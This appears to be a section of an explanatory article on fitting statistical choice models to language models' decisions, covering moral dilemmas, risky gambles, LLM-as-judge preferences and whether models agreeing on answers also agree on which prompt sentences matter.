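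Noise can't fully explain why the fitted distance falls as models get larger. The distance is about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. Adding noise to human priorities can't take a model much beyond 1.1 to 1.2, the distance for a model that chooses by coin toss, so the smallest models must weigh at least some attributes differently from people. The fall from 1.1 to 0.7 could come from better-matched priorities, greater consistency or both.

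The cosine would help to decide, and anyone could calculate it from the AMCEs that Takemoto has published for all 75 configurations. The cosine has two weaknesses. For a model that answers almost at random, the AMCEs are close to zero and sampling error mostly determines their direction. Noise also doesn't shrink all AMCEs by the same factor, because those near 1 can't grow much. Fitting a logit to the individual choices and applying the scale-factor test would avoid the second problem. Neither method would show whether a low AMCE comes from random choices or from switching between several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest some models do.

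### Risky choices in 20 models

In a study of gambles, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, estimated the noise separately from the preferences. They gave 20 language models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

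The prompts also presented each pair of gambles in both orders and with three instructions about explaining the choice. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble, from which the model had to infer the odds.

Their surrogate comes from prospect theory, a standard account of how people handle risk. The value of a chance p of winning x is

u = w(p) × x^σ, where w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

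and the probability of choosing gamble A over gamble B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u_A − u_B))

For gains, the chooser avoids risk when σ is below 1 and seeks it when σ is above 1. When γ is below 1, the chooser overweights small probabilities. Ge and colleagues call the scale, β, decisiveness. They estimate it separately for gains and losses, with an upper limit of 1,000. A chooser that always maximises the expected payoff has σ and γ of 1 and a very large β.

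| | σ, stated odds | β for gains and losses, stated odds | σ, past payoffs | β for gains and losses, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1,000 and 802 | 1.01 | 460 and 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 832 and 711 | 0.99 | 1,000 and 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 815 and 857 | 0.98 | 147 and 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 221 and 244 | 1.07 | 4.8 and 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 181 and 149 | 0.83 | 11 and 0.01 |
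| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 27 and 42 | 1.57 | 2.6 and 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 205 and 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.01 and 39 |
| People | 0.87 | 96 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 7 and 7 |

The models fell into two groups. The first three in the table, which Ge and colleagues call reasoning models, chose much as a maximiser of expected payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The other four, the conversational models, had correlations with the maximiser of less than 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or less across groups. Neither group chose much like people, and the highest correlation between people and any of the seven models was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

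This grouping comes directly from the models' choices, so it doesn't depend on the regression. Ge and colleagues also found the same grouping when they tried three wordings of the prompt on eight models. Open models split in the same way, and versions trained for mathematical reasoning joined the first group. That training also leads models to work through problems before answering, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mathematical training itself or working through the problem makes the difference.

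With stated odds, σ is similar for all seven models and for people, and the differences are mostly in β. But there are only three pairs of gambles, each in gains and in losses, so the surrogate makes just six different predictions from four parameters, and quite different parameters can fit equally well. The similar σ is therefore weak evidence that the models and people have the same attitude to risk and differ only in noise.

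GPT-5.1's estimated σ is 0.87, but the 95% bootstrap interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35 and doesn't contain the estimate. GPT-5.1 nearly always took the higher expected payoff, so its choices were close to perfect separation. Values of 0.87 for σ and 0.81 for γ rank the gambles in all three pairs correctly, and so do 1.33 and 1.16, even though the first set describes a chooser who avoids risk and the second describes one who seeks it.

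The human estimates are no more reliable. In a more common version of the equation, with one β and a separate parameter for loss aversion, σ for people falls from 0.87 to 0.04, which means that the size of a prize hardly matters. Both versions have a mean squared error of 0.004. Ge and colleagues say σ changes because the common version can't separate loss aversion from β when all outcomes are losses, and they advise against treating any of the parameters as precise.

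The past payoffs vary from one list to the next, so they give the regression more distinct cases. With them, GPT-5.1's σ is 1.01, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.03. But the presentation also changed how the conversational models behaved. All seven models moved away from maximising the expected payoff when they had to infer the odds, and the conversational ones moved much further. GPT-4.1 went from choosing consistently about gains and randomly about losses to the reverse. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash look almost equally cautious with stated odds, but Gemini 2.5 Flash looks strongly risk-seeking with past payoffs.

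Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to maximising the expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that improvement.

The conversational models were also sensitive to the order of the gambles, but the surrogate does not include order as a variable. Some of the apparent indecision in their β may therefore be a consistent position effect. Similarly, a β near zero for people's losses could mean that individuals chose at random or that they had firm but opposite preferences.

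### Preferences between answers

Language models now often judge other models' answers, and researchers have fitted regressions to these judgements to see what the judges favour. An early study, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), compared people with 32 language models. The researchers took pairs of answers from real chatbot conversations and automatically labelled each answer on 29 properties, such as harmlessness and admitting limits. They then used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how much each property affected preferences in each type of conversation.

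Each weight is the probability that a judge prefers an answer that is better on that property and equal on the rest, so 50% means indifference. People were less sensitive to errors than the models were. People also favoured answers that supported their own views and disliked answers that admitted limits.

These percentages are easy to read but still depend on the scale, so a noisier judge with the same priorities would show figures closer to 50%. The separate effects of the properties are also hard to estimate because in real answers the properties are correlated, as length and information content presumably are. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) avoids the scale problem by comparing how people and models rank such properties, since noise that shrinks all the weights equally doesn't change their order.

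Noise also can't turn a preference into an aversion. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) extracts properties from the differences between answers, rather than fixing them in advance, using a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a representation down into separate features. A logistic regression then estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Reddit users tended to reward answers that pointed to external resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. An unmeasured property that goes with such answers could still explain this difference in sign.

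### Equal answers and equal weights

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. For example, toy models A and C might choose between two products, one of which is one step better and one step cheaper. A has weights of 2 on quality and 1 on cheapness, and C has the reverse, so both have log-odds of 2 + 1 = 3 for that product and choose it 95% of the time. If the products were equal in quality, A would choose the cheaper one 73% of the time and C would choose it 88% of the time.

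When all the attributes favour the same option, any positive weights lead to that choice. If quality and price favour the same product in 90% of cases, and the products always differ by one step on each, noiseless versions of A and C agree 90% of the time despite their opposite priorities.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured both kinds of agreement in eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They use "surrogate" to mean an open model that stands in for a closed one, rather than a regression, but their method works for any two models. The main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For each question, they recorded the model's log-odds of answering "true", then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the log-odds again. The change is the deleted sentence's attribution, so if the log-odds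 are 3 with the whole prompt and 1 without a sentence, its attribution is 2.

For each pair of models, they then calculated R² between the two models' log-odds across questions, and between their attributions across sentences. Multiplying all of one model's log-odds by a constant changes neither figure. The median R² over the 55 pairs was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions, and agreement on the log-odds was higher in every pair. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168.

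Run-to-run noise does not explain the lower figure. Chlenski and colleagues repeated every model's run five times and estimated that, if noise were the only limit, any pair of models could reach an R² of at least 0.913. Correcting for noise raised the median R² only from 0.451 to 0.455.

But the gap between the two figures depends on which questions go into the comparison:

| Questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions | Pairs with higher agreement on log-odds |
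|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models correct | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 of 55 |
| Both correct, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both correct, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

When both models answer correctly, their log-odds are positive on every "true" question and negative on every "false" one. This alone produces a high R² if the two kinds of question are mixed. Within one kind, the log-odds differ only in confidence, and the models agree on confidence much less than on which sentences matter, so the order of the two figures reverses. The reversal is slight across all questions whose correct answer is "false", and large only among questions that both models get right and that have the same correct answer.

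This weakens the claim that models agree more on answers than on reasons, since most of the agreement on log-odds is agreement on "true" or "false". But giving the same answer still isn't evidence that two models use the same weights. Even when both models are right and the answer is "true", one model's attributions leave about 44% of the variance in the other's unexplained.

Agreement on answers still helps show which pairs of models are more alike. Across the 55 pairs, the two kinds of agreement had a rank correlation of 0.94. For individual questions, how strongly an answer depended on a single sentence was more informative. In the third of questions where Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended most on one sentence, its most influential passage sentence was the same as GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the remaining questions. In that third, choosing a sentence at random would have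 matched 29% of the time, and choosing the one with the most words in common with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models relied on the same sentence.
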